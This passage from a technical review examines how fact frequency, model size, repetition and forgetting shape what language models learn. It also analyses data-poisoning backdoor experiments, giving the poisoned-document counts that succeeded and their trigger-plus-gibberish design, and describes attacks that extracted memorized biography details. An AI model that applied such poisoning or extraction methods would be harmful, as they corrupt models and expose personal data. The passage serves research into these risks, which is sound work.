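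### Measuring the threshold

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 invented people into 100 groups whose frequencies followed a power law, and mixed their biographies into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size, they went through the groups from most to least frequent and took the frequency of the first group with accuracy below 80% as the threshold. The threshold fell as model size to the power of −1.152. Their fit of web-text loss against model size gave α = 0.283, so the formula predicts an exponent of −1.283.

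The measured and predicted exponents are close, but the difference matters over a wide range of model sizes. A tenfold increase in size lowers the threshold by a factor of 14 with the measured exponent and 19 with the predicted one. The experiment also doesn't establish that the threshold is a share of the data rather than a count. Within a single training run, a group with twice the frequency has twice the count, so a required count that falls with model size would produce the same line.

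The experiments with equally frequent biographies allow a rougher check. At 32 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model began to learn at a ratio of about 0.3. At the same ratio, the 410-million-parameter model had still learned almost nothing, but its data covered four times as many people, so each biography appeared a quarter as often. The frequency that each biography needed therefore fell by no more than about a factor of four in a model almost six times larger, which implies an exponent no steeper than about −0.8. Longer training might have lowered the larger model's threshold, but the result shows how much the estimate depends on the experiment.

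Gu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published models, using 14,000 questions drawn from an online database of facts. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used monthly views of the related Wikipedia page. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller models could, though the slope of this trend differed between families. They used the trend to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

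A different mechanism also predicts a threshold that falls with model size. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across 16 models of known size, parameter count and the number of published works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. They propose that facts overlap because a network stores more of them than it has independent directions for. Recall then succeeds when a fact's signal is stronger than the interference from other facts. In this account, frequent facts have stronger signals, and larger models have less interference.

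In this account, even a fact that isn't worth storing has some effect on the model, and recall improves gradually instead of jumping. With the simplest values of the account's constants, the threshold frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of model size, so it falls more slowly than Gu and colleagues measured. But Smith and colleagues can't measure those constants separately, and other values would give a steeper fall. A falling threshold is therefore evidence that model size and frequency can substitute for each other, but not for the knapsack argument in particular.

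### Learning more by discarding biographies

The knapsack argument makes a more surprising prediction. If half of the people are removed and the mixing ratio stays the same, each remaining biography appears twice as often. This could lift the remaining facts above the threshold, so a model might learn more facts from less varied data. Gu and colleagues tested this with the 410-million-parameter model at a ratio of 0.2 and 32 billion tokens:

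| People kept | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy | Accuracy × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | about 50 | 0.4% | about 5,000, no better than guessing |
| 800,000 | about 80 | 1.2% | about 10,000 |
| 720,000 | about 90 | 39.8% | about 287,000 |
| 640,000 | about 100 | 37.5% | about 240,000 |
| 320,000 | about 200 | 23.5% | about 75,000 |

Removing almost half of the people from the data raised the amount the model learned from almost nothing to the equivalent of 287,000 complete biographies. The gain between 800,000 and 720,000 people is especially striking, because each remaining biography appeared only about 11% more often.

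The last row fits the theory poorly. Each of the 320,000 people appeared more than twice as often as each of the 720,000, so accuracy should have been higher, but it was lower. Chance may partly explain this, because Gu and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat every experiment with different random seeds. Removing people also raised each remaining biography's count along with its share, so a count threshold between 80 and 90 could alone explain the jump, but it could not explain why the same model had failed after 200 appearances when all 1.28 million people were included.

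The loss on web text shows the trade-off more directly. It was 2.667 without any biographies and 2.668 with all 1.28 million people, as if the model had used hardly any capacity for them. In the three runs where the model learned a substantial number of biographies, the loss rose to between 2.686 and 2.688, as expected if biographies and web text compete for capacity. However, the loss also rose to 2.688 with 800,000 people, when accuracy was only 1.2%. The model may have stored some information about many people, but not enough to answer correctly.

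The method also worked on text about real people. Gu and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture containing 275,000 biographies from Wikipedia and paraphrases of them. At a ratio of 0.1, discarding half of the biographies quadrupled the number of birth dates the model learned. Keeping all the biographies and adding very short versions, with just a name, birth date and occupation, worked even better. When the short versions amounted to 30% of the original text's tokens, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned about 20 times as many facts.

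Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found a related problem when the facts alone exceed a model's capacity. Such a model learns fewer facts than it could fit, and fewer still when some facts are much more common than others. They propose using the training loss to select data with fewer facts.

Part of the reason may be that training minimizes loss, which can fall without much gain in accuracy. If all facts are equally frequent, storing half the bits of every fact and storing every bit of half the facts use the same capacity and lower the expected loss equally. But a model that stores only half of each fact may answer hardly any questions correctly.

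### When limited capacity is not the explanation

The derivation assumes a fully trained model, one that has reached the lowest loss its capacity allows. Real training stops earlier, and the measured training times show that the threshold can change with longer training. At a ratio of 0.3, the 70-million-parameter model scored 7.3% after 32 billion tokens but reached 40% with more training. Its failure at a ratio of 0.2 after 3,000 appearances could therefore mean that it was learning extremely slowly, not that it would never learn. The 410-million-parameter model's result after 200 appearances is even weaker evidence that a model would never learn, since Allen-Zhu and Li needed 1,000 appearances to fill their models to capacity.

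Some of the jumps occurred where capacity was very unlikely to be scarce. Gu and colleagues also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens, or about one token for every seven parameters, with biographies of 10,000 people. At 46 bits each, those biographies would occupy about 0.003% of the model's estimated capacity. Accuracy still rose suddenly as the mixing ratio increased. In such a short run, the model may simply have needed more exposures to each biography, which a higher ratio also provided.

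Similar jumps occur for skills that take little storage. A 70-million-parameter model learned to find the largest of 30 numbers with 60% accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10<sup>60</sup> possible lists, so it must have learned a procedure rather than memorized answers. A short procedure that helps with many predictions should be worth storing even if examples of it are rare in the training data. A sudden improvement on this task therefore seems more likely to reflect how long the network takes to find the procedure than a lack of room to store it.

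The main experiments also used far more inserted data than most of the cases in the previous sections. Fifteen million bits is a lot for a 70-million-parameter model to store, whereas a ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits. The mixing ratios were also high; for comparison, Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens.

In theory the total amount shouldn't matter, because the threshold applies to the frequency of each fact. But none of the fixed-count runs used a small set of facts, and the experiment with 10,000 people at a ratio of 0.01 varied count and share together. At a ratio of 0.2, each biography appeared about every 170 million tokens, and the 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them. The 2-billion-parameter model of Souly and colleagues learned its backdoor from documents about 320 million tokens apart, but it was much larger and had to learn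 one simple behaviour rather than the details of 320,000 people.

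## What do repeated copies of the same data teach, and what do they cost?

A developer who wants a model to see a rare fact more often, but has no new documents about it, can train on the old ones again. This can mean making several passes over the whole corpus or copying only the documents that contain the fact. Suppose 10 documents in a corpus of 1 million mention a certain bridge:

| Training data | Documents processed | Exposures to the bridge | Share |
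|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001% |
| Four passes over everything | 4,000,000 | 40 | 0.001% |
| One pass, with four copies of the 10 documents | 1,000,030 | 40 | 0.004% |

Under the share hypothesis, four passes teach the model no more about the bridge than one, but copying the 10 documents helps. Under the count hypothesis, both methods help equally. Comparing one pass with four tests whether count matters at a fixed share, and comparing the last two rows tests whether share matters at a fixed count. Comparing the first and last rows cannot separate the two effects, because count and share rise together.

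The four-pass run resembles dilution, except that the extra text is repeated. Bordt and colleagues found that forgetting stopped early when training kept repeating the same text, so extra passes may erase a fact less than the same amount of fresh text would.

Most research on repetition measures loss on held-out text, which the model has never seen. This shows how much the model learns about language in general from a repeated exposure compared with a fresh one, and whether memorizing the copies makes it worse at everything else. It doesn't show how well the model remembers the copies.

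### Repeating a small part of the corpus

In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In their main comparison, 90% of the tokens were unique, and the other 10% came from a small set of text repeated many times. The set could be 1% of the training data shown 10 times, for example, or 0.01% shown 1,000 times.

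The damage was greatest between these extremes. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared about 100 times, making up 10% of training. It then predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Leaving out the repeated data would have done much less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues explain this with some rough arithmetic. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one with 400 million has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose the larger model memorizes the repeated text perfectly, but this takes so much capacity that it predicts everything else only as well as the smaller model. Its average training loss is then

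0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly below 2.0. Training lowers the average, so it favours memorizing the copies even though the loss on new text rises by 10%. This is the same trade-off as in the knapsack argument, with copied text in place of biographies.

It also suggests why the harm peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. The model can't memorize a large set that it sees only a few times, and it needs little capacity to memorize a tiny set that it sees thousands of times. In between, the model can memorize the set, but doing so uses a lot of capacity.

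The capacity estimates from the previous section allow a rough check. A loss of 2.0 is about 2.9 bits per token, and at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 800 million parameters can store about 1.6 billion bits:

| Times repeated | Distinct tokens in the repeated set | Memory needed, as a fraction of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 billion | 180% |
| 100 | 100 million | 18% |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 2% |
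| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.2% |

The observed peak is consistent with the explanation, since it occurs at the largest set in the table that would fit. But 18% of the capacity is much less than the half that the model seemed to lose, so limited capacity may not be the whole explanation.

Repeated data harmed copying more than it harmed the prediction of ordinary text. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. With 3% repeated data, at the most harmful number of repeats, models copied as badly as models a third of their size, while their loss on ordinary text matched that of models at most 15% smaller. They also found damage to induction heads, parts of a network that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. In one very small model trained without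 repetition, the probability of completing "Pot" as "Potters" was above 97% for the last three appearances of the name, compared with below 4% when 10% of the training data was repeated.

The researchers also fine-tuned a damaged model on computer code. It soon forgot the repeated text but still did worse than a model trained on code from scratch.

### A newer test of the same effect

Every model in the 2022 experiment trained on 100 billion tokens, so the small models had far more data per parameter than the large ones. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead scaled the data with the model, using 5 to 80 tokens per parameter. They trained six models with 34 million to 344 million parameters and again took 10% of the tokens from a repeated set.

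The loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition. Even small increases in loss matter, because it takes a lot of compute to reduce loss slightly. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeating a tenth of the data made the largest model only as good as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute.

For larger models, the most harmful repeated set was larger and repeated fewer times. The worst case was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for the smallest model and 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest. At 2 bits per parameter, memorizing these sets would take less than 1% of the smallest model's capacity and about 3% of the largest's. Memorizing such small sets seems unlikely to leave the models much less capacity for other data.

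Chudnovsky and colleagues found that the most harmful number of repeats barely changed with training length, which also fits poorly with the capacity explanation. If the harm peaked when the repeated set reached a certain size, it should peak at 16 times as many repeats in a run 16 times longer, because the set would then be the same size. At the most harmful number of repeats, each repeated document made up a much smaller share of the data in the longer runs, so the result fits the count hypothesis if the harm starts when the model memorizes the copies. The peaks were broad, though, and the experiments with larger models didn't cover the full range of training lengths.

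The researchers offer a statistical explanation that doesn't depend on how language models work. Every document has accidental features, and these cancel out over many different documents but not over many copies of one. Suppose someone estimates an average from 1,000 independent measurements, each with a variance of 1. The variance of the estimate is 1/1,000, or 0.001. If 900 of the measurements are independent and the other 100 are copies of a single one, the variance is

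(900 + 100²) / 1,000² = 0.0109,

almost 11 times as large. Discarding the copies would give 1/900, or about 0.0011. The copies do so much harm because their errors all point the same way, so 100 copies contribute 100² to the sum instead of 100.

This example has only one number to estimate, so concentrating the copies on fewer measurements always makes the estimate worse. A model with many parameters can fit a handful of repeated examples exactly by distorting only a few directions in its parameter space, which limits the damage. Chudnovsky and colleagues derived the error for a linear regression that sees only some of the relevant features. In their simulations, the error peaked at an intermediate number of repeats, as it did in the language models. The size of the most harmful repeated set also grew with the number of features the regression could use.

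### Repeating the whole corpus

Training on a whole corpus several times does much less harm than training on many copies of a small part of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). The largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion.

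To describe how the value of repetition declines, they assumed that a token loses a fixed fraction of its remaining value with each pass. The total value is then a geometric sum, written out in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) as

*U* [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + …],

where *U* is the number of unique tokens and δ is the fraction lost per pass. Muennighoff and colleagues use a smooth approximation. After *R* extra passes, the data is worth

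*U* + *UH*(1 − exp(−*R*/*H*))

fresh tokens, where *H* is a constant that they estimated at about 15.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *U* | *U* |
| 4 | 4*U* | 3.7*U* |
| 16 | 16*U* | 10.5*U* |
| 64 | 64*U* | 15.8*U* |
| Unlimited | – | 16*U* |

By this formula, four passes over a dataset are worth 93% as much as one pass over four times as much fresh data. After 16 passes, the next repeated token is worth about 37% of a fresh one, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16 times the original data. Data share can't explain this continued improvement, because it stays the same throughout the table. Exposure count alone can't explain it either, because an exposure from a copied document becomes worth less than one from a new document.

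The formula can't describe runs in which too much repetition makes a model worse, because the value it assigns to the data never falls. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including one with 44 passes, and note that their formula badly underestimates the final loss in such cases.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, avoided the problem by measuring the cost of repetition directly. They compared each run with one on the same number of fresh tokens, using models with 23 million to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes over web text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

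0.0203 *z*<sup>1.07</sup>,

where *z* is the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. Four passes with 5 unique tokens per parameter give a *z* of 0.6 and a cost of about 0.012. With 20 unique tokens per parameter, the cost falls to about 0.003.

A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data, close to the earlier result, but the value then fell faster. On average, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones after four to five passes in runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs of 300 tokens per parameter. Under the 2023 formula, that happens only after about 25 passes. One possible reason for the difference is that Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, and they say weight decay makes repetition less harmful.

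Their formula explains why larger models seem to tolerate less repetition in some experiments but not in others. When every model trained on the same 1 billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the amount of unique web text grew with the model, the best number stayed near 4 at every size. A larger model therefore tolerates fewer passes only if it has less unique data per parameter. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) derives the claim in its title from a theoretical analysis of linear regression.

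The limits also depend on how developers train the model. According to Chai and Xiong, Kim and colleagues found in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025) that loss can keep falling as models grow, even without more data, when developers use strong weight decay and combine several models.

The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a separate 59-million-parameter model on each of seven sources. After 16 passes, the model trained on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte worse than at its best, while the one trained on books had not got worse. Code is more predictable than prose, and the more predictable sources generally tolerated less repetition.

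### The same copies in a different order

The order in which a model sees repeated copies can affect how much it learns more than the number of passes does. Chai and Xiong split a corpus of 1 billion tokens into pieces. They trained some models on the whole corpus several times, and others on each piece several times before moving to the next. Every document had the same count and share in both cases, but repeating piece by piece raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the pieces within each pass changed the loss by less than 0.01.

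The models that trained on each piece several times in a row also predicted their training text barely better than new text. They had probably forgotten most of the early pieces by the end of training, as the *Hubble* model forgot passages that appeared only in the first quarter of its run. Repeating a document in quick succession therefore seems a poor way to make a model learn from it or remember it.

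Concentrating the copies on fewer documents also raised the loss slightly. Chai and Xiong compared a run in which half of the training data consisted of texts shown twice with a run in which a third consisted of texts shown four times. Repeats made up a quarter of the tokens in both runs, but the loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher with four copies.

Data can be repeated far more times in fine-tuning than in pretraining before it harms the model. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 4 billion tokens of web text and 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. They could repeat the smaller dataset up to 64 times in fine-tuning before the model got worse at predicting new text of the same kind. The limit was 32 times when the data came at the end of pretraining, under a single learning-rate schedule.

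Limits on repeating a whole corpus don't apply to this case. For 64 passes over 4 million tokens, Chai and Xiong's formula would predict an extra loss of more than 80 bits per byte, although a byte contains only eight bits. The model may tolerate so many copies because it already knows English from billions of other tokens and doesn't have to learn it from the repeated ones.

Kotha and Liang then moved some of the web text from pretraining into the fine-tuning stage, a method called replay. Each maths, code or instruction example still appeared the same number of times and made up the same share of the whole run, but the examples were further apart. This improved predictions on new text of the same kind as much as training on 1.09 to 1.87 times as many examples would have. Replay stopped helping with code when three quarters of the code examples had already appeared in pretraining.

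They also tested replay on Llama 3.1 8B, this time adding general text without removing any other text. Accuracy rose by up to 2% on questions in Basque and up to 4.5% on web navigation tasks. The model improved on Basque even though the share of Basque text fell and its count stayed the same. Dilution improved learning here, as it did when clean lists strengthened a backdoor. The researchers suggest that general text reduces overfitting to a small dataset, or reduces the jump in loss when fine-tuning begins, but they haven't established either cause.

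These tests measured skill on new examples, not memory of the repeated ones. Replay could make a model better at Basque but worse at reciting the Basque documents it trained on.

### Removing copies

Deduplication means removing repeated text from a corpus before training. Lee and colleagues' *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* and Kandpal and colleagues' *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* both recommended it in 2022. Deduplication lowers a repeated text's count and share by almost the same factor, so both hypotheses predict that it reduces memorization.

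Wei and colleagues recommend combining deduplication with dilution, and their results show that deduplication can achieve much more. In the larger *Hubble* corpus, 64 copies of a book passage clearly affected the 8-billion-parameter model's loss and one copy had almost no effect, so a developer who removed 63 of the 64 could expect a large drop in memorization. To reduce the passage's share by the same factor through dilution, the developer would have to expand the corpus from 500 billion tokens to 32 trillion, and if the count hypothesis were right, even that wouldn't reduce memorization.

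Removing copies should also protect general quality if the copies make up enough of the corpus. Hernandez and colleagues found serious damage to a model's ability to copy text when repeated data made up 3% of the tokens. The texts inserted in *Hubble* made up less than 0.1%, and Wei and colleagues saw no decline on general tests.

### What counts as one exposure?

Deduplication software finds texts that share most of their wording, but a translation or a paraphrase can teach a model the same thing in different words. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that whether two texts are duplicates depends partly on the model. They altered 1,000 web documents in several ways, including translating them into Chinese, French and German, and compared the gradients from the original and altered versions. Similar gradients mean that training on either version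 would change the model in similar ways.

In weaker models, a document's gradient was often no more similar to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated English document. In more capable models, the gradients of the original and the translation were clearly more similar. As models improve, training on a translation therefore becomes more like training on the original again.

Kazdan and colleagues turn this into a formula for the effective number of documents. Suppose a model trains on *n* documents that express *K* different meanings equally often, and let ρ be the fraction of the gradient's variation that comes from meaning and not wording. The documents are then worth about

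*n* / [1 + ρ(*n* − 1)/*K*]

independent ones. Take 10 million documents with 1 million meanings. If ρ is 0, the model treats them all as different, and they are worth 10 million. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth 5 million, and if ρ is 1, only about 900,000. The same corpus therefore contains fewer distinct lessons for a more capable model, but more exposures to each.

Paraphrased duplicates complicate experiments on dilution. In a comparison of about 190 million web documents by meaning, close matches became much more common than smaller samples had suggested once a sample passed about 10 million documents. Adding ordinary text to a corpus may therefore add paraphrases of a well-known fact, raising the fact's count while the experimenter believes it is fixed. Invented biographies and backdoor triggers largely avoid this problem, because no one else has written about them.

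The researchers couldn't train models large enough to test the effect of paraphrases directly, so they used exact copies instead. Drawing training documents from a limited pool barely affected small models, but the harm grew with model size. The larger models also trained on more data, so their training repeated each document more often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the same number of copies harms larger models more.

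Chai and Xiong trained a 45-million-parameter model on repeated copies of the same text, but split the words into different tokens on each pass. With up to four passes, this made the model slightly worse, but with 16 it lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte. Varying the tokens seems to prevent some of the harm from heavy repetition, even though it gives the model no new information.

*Hubble* includes the most direct test of whether paraphrases count as exposures. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, which were checked to make sure they kept all the personal details. A biography assigned 16 copies therefore appeared in 16 wordings, and the models were exposed to each fact as many times as models trained on exact copies.

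When an attacker knew every detail but one and had to pick the missing one from a list, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies and 89% of the time on the one trained on paraphrases. Training on paraphrases leaked more when the attacker knew only the name. Exact copies tie a fact to the words around it, which helps only an attacker who can supply those words. The leak from paraphrases also depended on model size, since the 1-billion-parameter model trained on them didn't reveal details when it had to write them out from the name alone.

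Paraphrases gave no benefit on MMLU questions. In another test, Wei and colleagues inserted some reasoning problems into the training data as multiple-choice questions and tested the models on the same problems as fill-in-the-blank sentences. Accuracy fell as the number of inserted copies rose.

These models were weak at such tasks to begin with. Even the larger one scored close to chance on MMLU after training on 100 billion tokens without leaked questions. If Kazdan and colleagues are right that more capable models respond more to meaning than to wording, a stronger model might benefit from paraphrased questions that did not help the larger model here.

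## Can one account explain both constant counts and dilution?

In September 2026, Gao and colleagues published a single formula that contains both hypotheses. It adds forgetting to the simplest model of repeated exposure. As before, a pattern's strength runs from 0 to 1, and each exposure closes a fraction η of the remaining gap to 1. The strength also shrinks by a fraction *d*, the forgetting rate, after every step, whether or not that step contained the pattern.

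If a step contains the pattern with probability *p*, the expected gain per step is β(1 − strength), where β = (1 − *d*)η*p*, and the expected loss is *d* × strength. Gain and loss balance when the strength reaches β/(*d* + β). Starting from 0, the distance to that level shrinks by a factor of 1 − *d* − β per step, so the expected strength after *t* steps is

strength = β/(*d* + β) × [1 − (1 − *d* − β)<sup>*t*</sup>].

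When η*p* and *d* are small, the result depends on only two quantities. One is η*n*, where *n* = *pt* is the expected number of exposures, and the other is *td*, which measures how much forgetting the run allows:

strength ≈ η*n*/(η*n* + *td*) × [1 − exp(−(η*n* + *td*))].

If *td* is far below 1, the *td* term drops out and the strength is 1 − exp(−η*n*), the earlier formula without forgetting, in which only the count matters. If *td* is large, the exponential term vanishes and the strength settles at η*p*/(η*p* + *d*), which depends on how the pattern's share compares with *d*/η and not on the length of training.

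Suppose η is 0.1 and a pattern has 10 expected exposures. Without forgetting, its strength ends at about 0.63 however long the run. With *d* = 0.00001, the length of the run matters a great deal:

| Steps | *td* | Share of the data | Strength after 10 exposures | Exposures needed for a strength of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.61 | about 7 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.43 | about 13 |
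| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | about 100 |
| 10 million | 100 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | about 1,000 |

In the last column, the first tenfold increase in training less than doubles the required count, while the last multiplies it by ten. An experimenter who tested only the first two rows would conclude that the count is nearly constant, while one who tested only the last two would conclude that a pattern needs a fixed share of the data, about 1 in 10,000.

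The formula also implies a limit on how many patterns a model can retain. Gao and colleagues simulated 10,000 separate patterns, with the share of the *k*th most common proportional to *k*<sup>−1.2</sup>. With longer training, the simulated memory at first retained more patterns, including rarer ones, but the number then levelled off because the remaining patterns faded faster than new exposures could restore them.

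### Equal counts at different times

With forgetting, an exposure *s* steps before the end of training keeps only about (1 − *d*)<sup>*s*</sup> of its effect. Late exposures should therefore affect the final model more than early ones, even when the count and overall share are identical.

Gao and colleagues tested this on a small neural network with 13,880 parameters, which had to learn the correct label for each of 512 inputs. Weight decay supplied the forgetting. Every run had 600 steps and exactly the same 153,600 examples for a given random seed, including 55,512 extra examples of 128 chosen inputs. The researchers placed these extras at the start, spread them evenly, or put them at the end. With a weight decay of 1.2% per step, the average probability of the correct label was:

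| Placement of the extra examples | Chosen inputs | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Spread evenly | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| At the end | 0.72 | 0.14 |

Without weight decay, moving the extras from the start to the end raised the probability for the chosen inputs by only 0.02, compared with 0.31 here. The exposure count was the same in every row, so count alone can't explain what the network retained.

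This experiment was well within the range where share matters, since 600 steps at 1.2% give a *td* of about 7. The late placement also filled the last third of training with only the chosen inputs, so the others had no exposures then. Some of their decline may come from interference between inputs that share parameters, not from decay.

Late exposures don't always have more effect than early ones in larger models. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with a learning rate that fell steadily towards zero, poisoned examples at the end of training had little effect. An exposure's final effect depends on both the learning rate when it occurs and how much the model forgets afterwards.

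### How well the formula fits

In a second experiment with the same network, Gao and colleagues varied the weight decay and how often the chosen inputs appeared. Without weight decay, the network learned even the rarest chosen inputs in every run. With weight decay of 2.1% per step, it learned none of them, even when they appeared about 3.4 times as often as usual. At 1.2%, the same increase in frequency raised the fraction it learned from 1% to 82%. This is consistent with a threshold that rises with forgetting, but every run had 600 steps, so a higher share also meant a higher count.

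The network's results did not match the formula, which predicts that doubling a small forgetting rate roughly doubles the share of the data a pattern needs. In the network, the required share rose as the forgetting rate to the power of 3.05, so doubling the rate increased the share about eightfold.

The formula also implies that the ratio (1 − *d*)η*p*/*d* should be enough to predict what the network retains in the long run. Predictions from this ratio had a typical error of 0.18 in the probability of the correct label, while predictions from weight decay alone had an error of 0.11. A flexible curve that used both frequency and weight decay reduced the error to 0.04. Frequency and weight decay both matter, but they don't combine the way the formula assumes, even in a tiny network whose forgetting rate the researchers controlled.

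Language models also depart from the formula in how they forget. A constant *d* makes forgetting exponential, but Souly and colleagues and others found that forgetting is fast at first and then slows. Suppose that the fraction of an exposure's effect remaining after *s* steps is proportional to *s*<sup>−*k*</sup>, with *k* between 0 and 1. As long as the pattern is far from fully learned, *n* exposures spread evenly over *t* steps then leave a total effect proportional to *nt*<sup>−*k*</sup>, so the required count grows as *t*<sup>*k*</sup>. With *k* = 0.2, a run 100 times longer needs only 2.5 times as many exposures, and a pure share rule never applies, however long the run. With exponential forgetting, once runs are long enough, the same increase in length requires 100 times as many.

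### The count implied by a capacity threshold

A constant count could also arise without any role for forgetting. In the knapsack argument of Gu and colleagues, a fact is worth storing only if its share of the data exceeds a threshold proportional to *M*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, where *M* is model size. Because compute-optimal training enlarges the corpus in proportion to *M*, the required count falls much more slowly, as *M*<sup>−α</sup>. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the smallest and largest models in the main poisoning experiment, *M* grows by a factor of about 21.7:

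| Threshold exponent | Fall in the required share | Required count in the largest model, compared with the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.152 (measured) | about 35-fold | 63% |
| 1.283 (predicted) | about 52-fold | 42% |

Gu and colleagues don't make this calculation. It is an inference from their results on facts, and a backdoor may follow a different law.

If the law does carry over, both exponents are compatible with the poisoning results. In that experiment, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded at every model size, so the largest model could require anywhere from 40% to 250% as many documents as the smallest. Any threshold exponent between about 0.7 and 1.3 fits, which makes the agreement weak evidence for the knapsack argument. A threshold that fell only with the square root of model size, as in the simplest version of Smith and colleagues' interference account, would not fit, because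 the largest model would then need about 4.7 times as many documents as the smallest.

In this account, the count stays nearly constant because larger models can learn from a smaller share of the data, which almost cancels the effect of dilution. If a developer enlarged the corpus without enlarging the model, the count would rise.

### Testing the threshold at a fixed model size

For a model of fixed size, the threshold is a fixed share of the corpus, so the number of poisoned documents needed should rise in proportion to corpus size. Souly and colleagues trained models on half and double the usual amount of data, and 100 poisoned documents failed in the smaller corpora. The larger corpora were four times the size, so they should have needed more than 400, but 250 were enough.

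So a capacity threshold can't have set the required count in these runs, probably because the backdoor was well worth storing at every share tested. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary opening, the trigger, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns to expect gibberish after the trigger improves hundreds of predictions per document by storing one simple rule. Storing a birth date improves only a few predictions in a biography, and the model has to store a separate date for each person.

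The poisoned documents also made up a larger share of the training data than each biography that Gu and colleagues' smallest models failed to learn. At a mixing ratio of 0.2 with 320,000 people, each biography made up about 0.00006% of the training tokens. Even in the 24-billion-token corpus, the 250 poisoned documents together made up about 0.0018%, almost 30 times as much.

If the backdoor was above the threshold throughout, 100 documents failed because they provided too little training, not because the model lacked capacity. That also undermines the capacity explanation for the main experiment. The effects of share and model size may cancel out for facts, but the fixed-size runs suggest that the backdoor count would have been nearly constant even without that cancellation.

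Forgetting passes this test more easily, provided it is slow. If a strength of 0.5 counts as success, the formula's required count rises 1.6-fold when *td* goes from 0.25 to 1, and 2.2-fold when it goes from 0.5 to 2. The backdoors' successes and failures show that the required count rose at most 2.5-fold as the data increased fourfold, and the learning curves suggest it rose no more than about 1.7-fold or 2-fold, depending on model size. So *td* must have been no more than about 1 or 2 when the backdoor took hold in the longest runs.

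The falling learning rate is a more plausible reason than forgetting for why the smallest compute-optimal model needed more exposures before it responded when its corpus contained 250 poisoned documents instead of 500. With forgetting, the formula reproduces this delay if *td* reaches about 1.8 over the run. In a corpus twice as large, *td* would then be 3.6, and 250 documents would leave a strength of only about 0.36, so the backdoor should have failed there, but it didn't.

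### How the backdoor and *Hubble* experiments differ

Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus weakened memorization at the same number of copies, which seems to contradict the backdoor result. But the experiments differed in almost everything except the idea of holding the count fixed:

| | Souly and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 1 billion and 8 billion |
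| Change in data at a fixed model size | Fourfold: 6 to 24 billion or 20 to 80 billion tokens | Fivefold: 100 to 500 billion tokens |
| Amount of data compared with compute-optimal | 0.5 to 2 times | 0.7 to 3.7 times (8 billion), 4.4 to 22 times (1 billion) |
| Inserted material | Different documents with the same trigger and behaviour | Copies of many separate texts |
| Exposures | 100, 250 or 500 to one pattern | 0 to 256 to each text |
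| Average length of an exposure | 1,680 tokens | about 100 tokens |
| Average gap between exposures | 24 to 320 million tokens in the fixed-size runs with 250 documents | 6 to 31 billion tokens for a text with 16 copies |
| Test | Whether the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50 | Loss, choice between answers, and generated text |
| Runs per condition | Three | One |

The two results don't clearly conflict at similar counts. With 256 copies in the larger *Hubble* corpus, the loss perfectly separated inserted texts from unseen ones at both model sizes. There were signs of incomplete memorization at lower counts, such as 4 or 16, but the backdoor experiment did not include counts that low. A backdoor might also have weakened with dilution if the researchers had tested a count just above its threshold.

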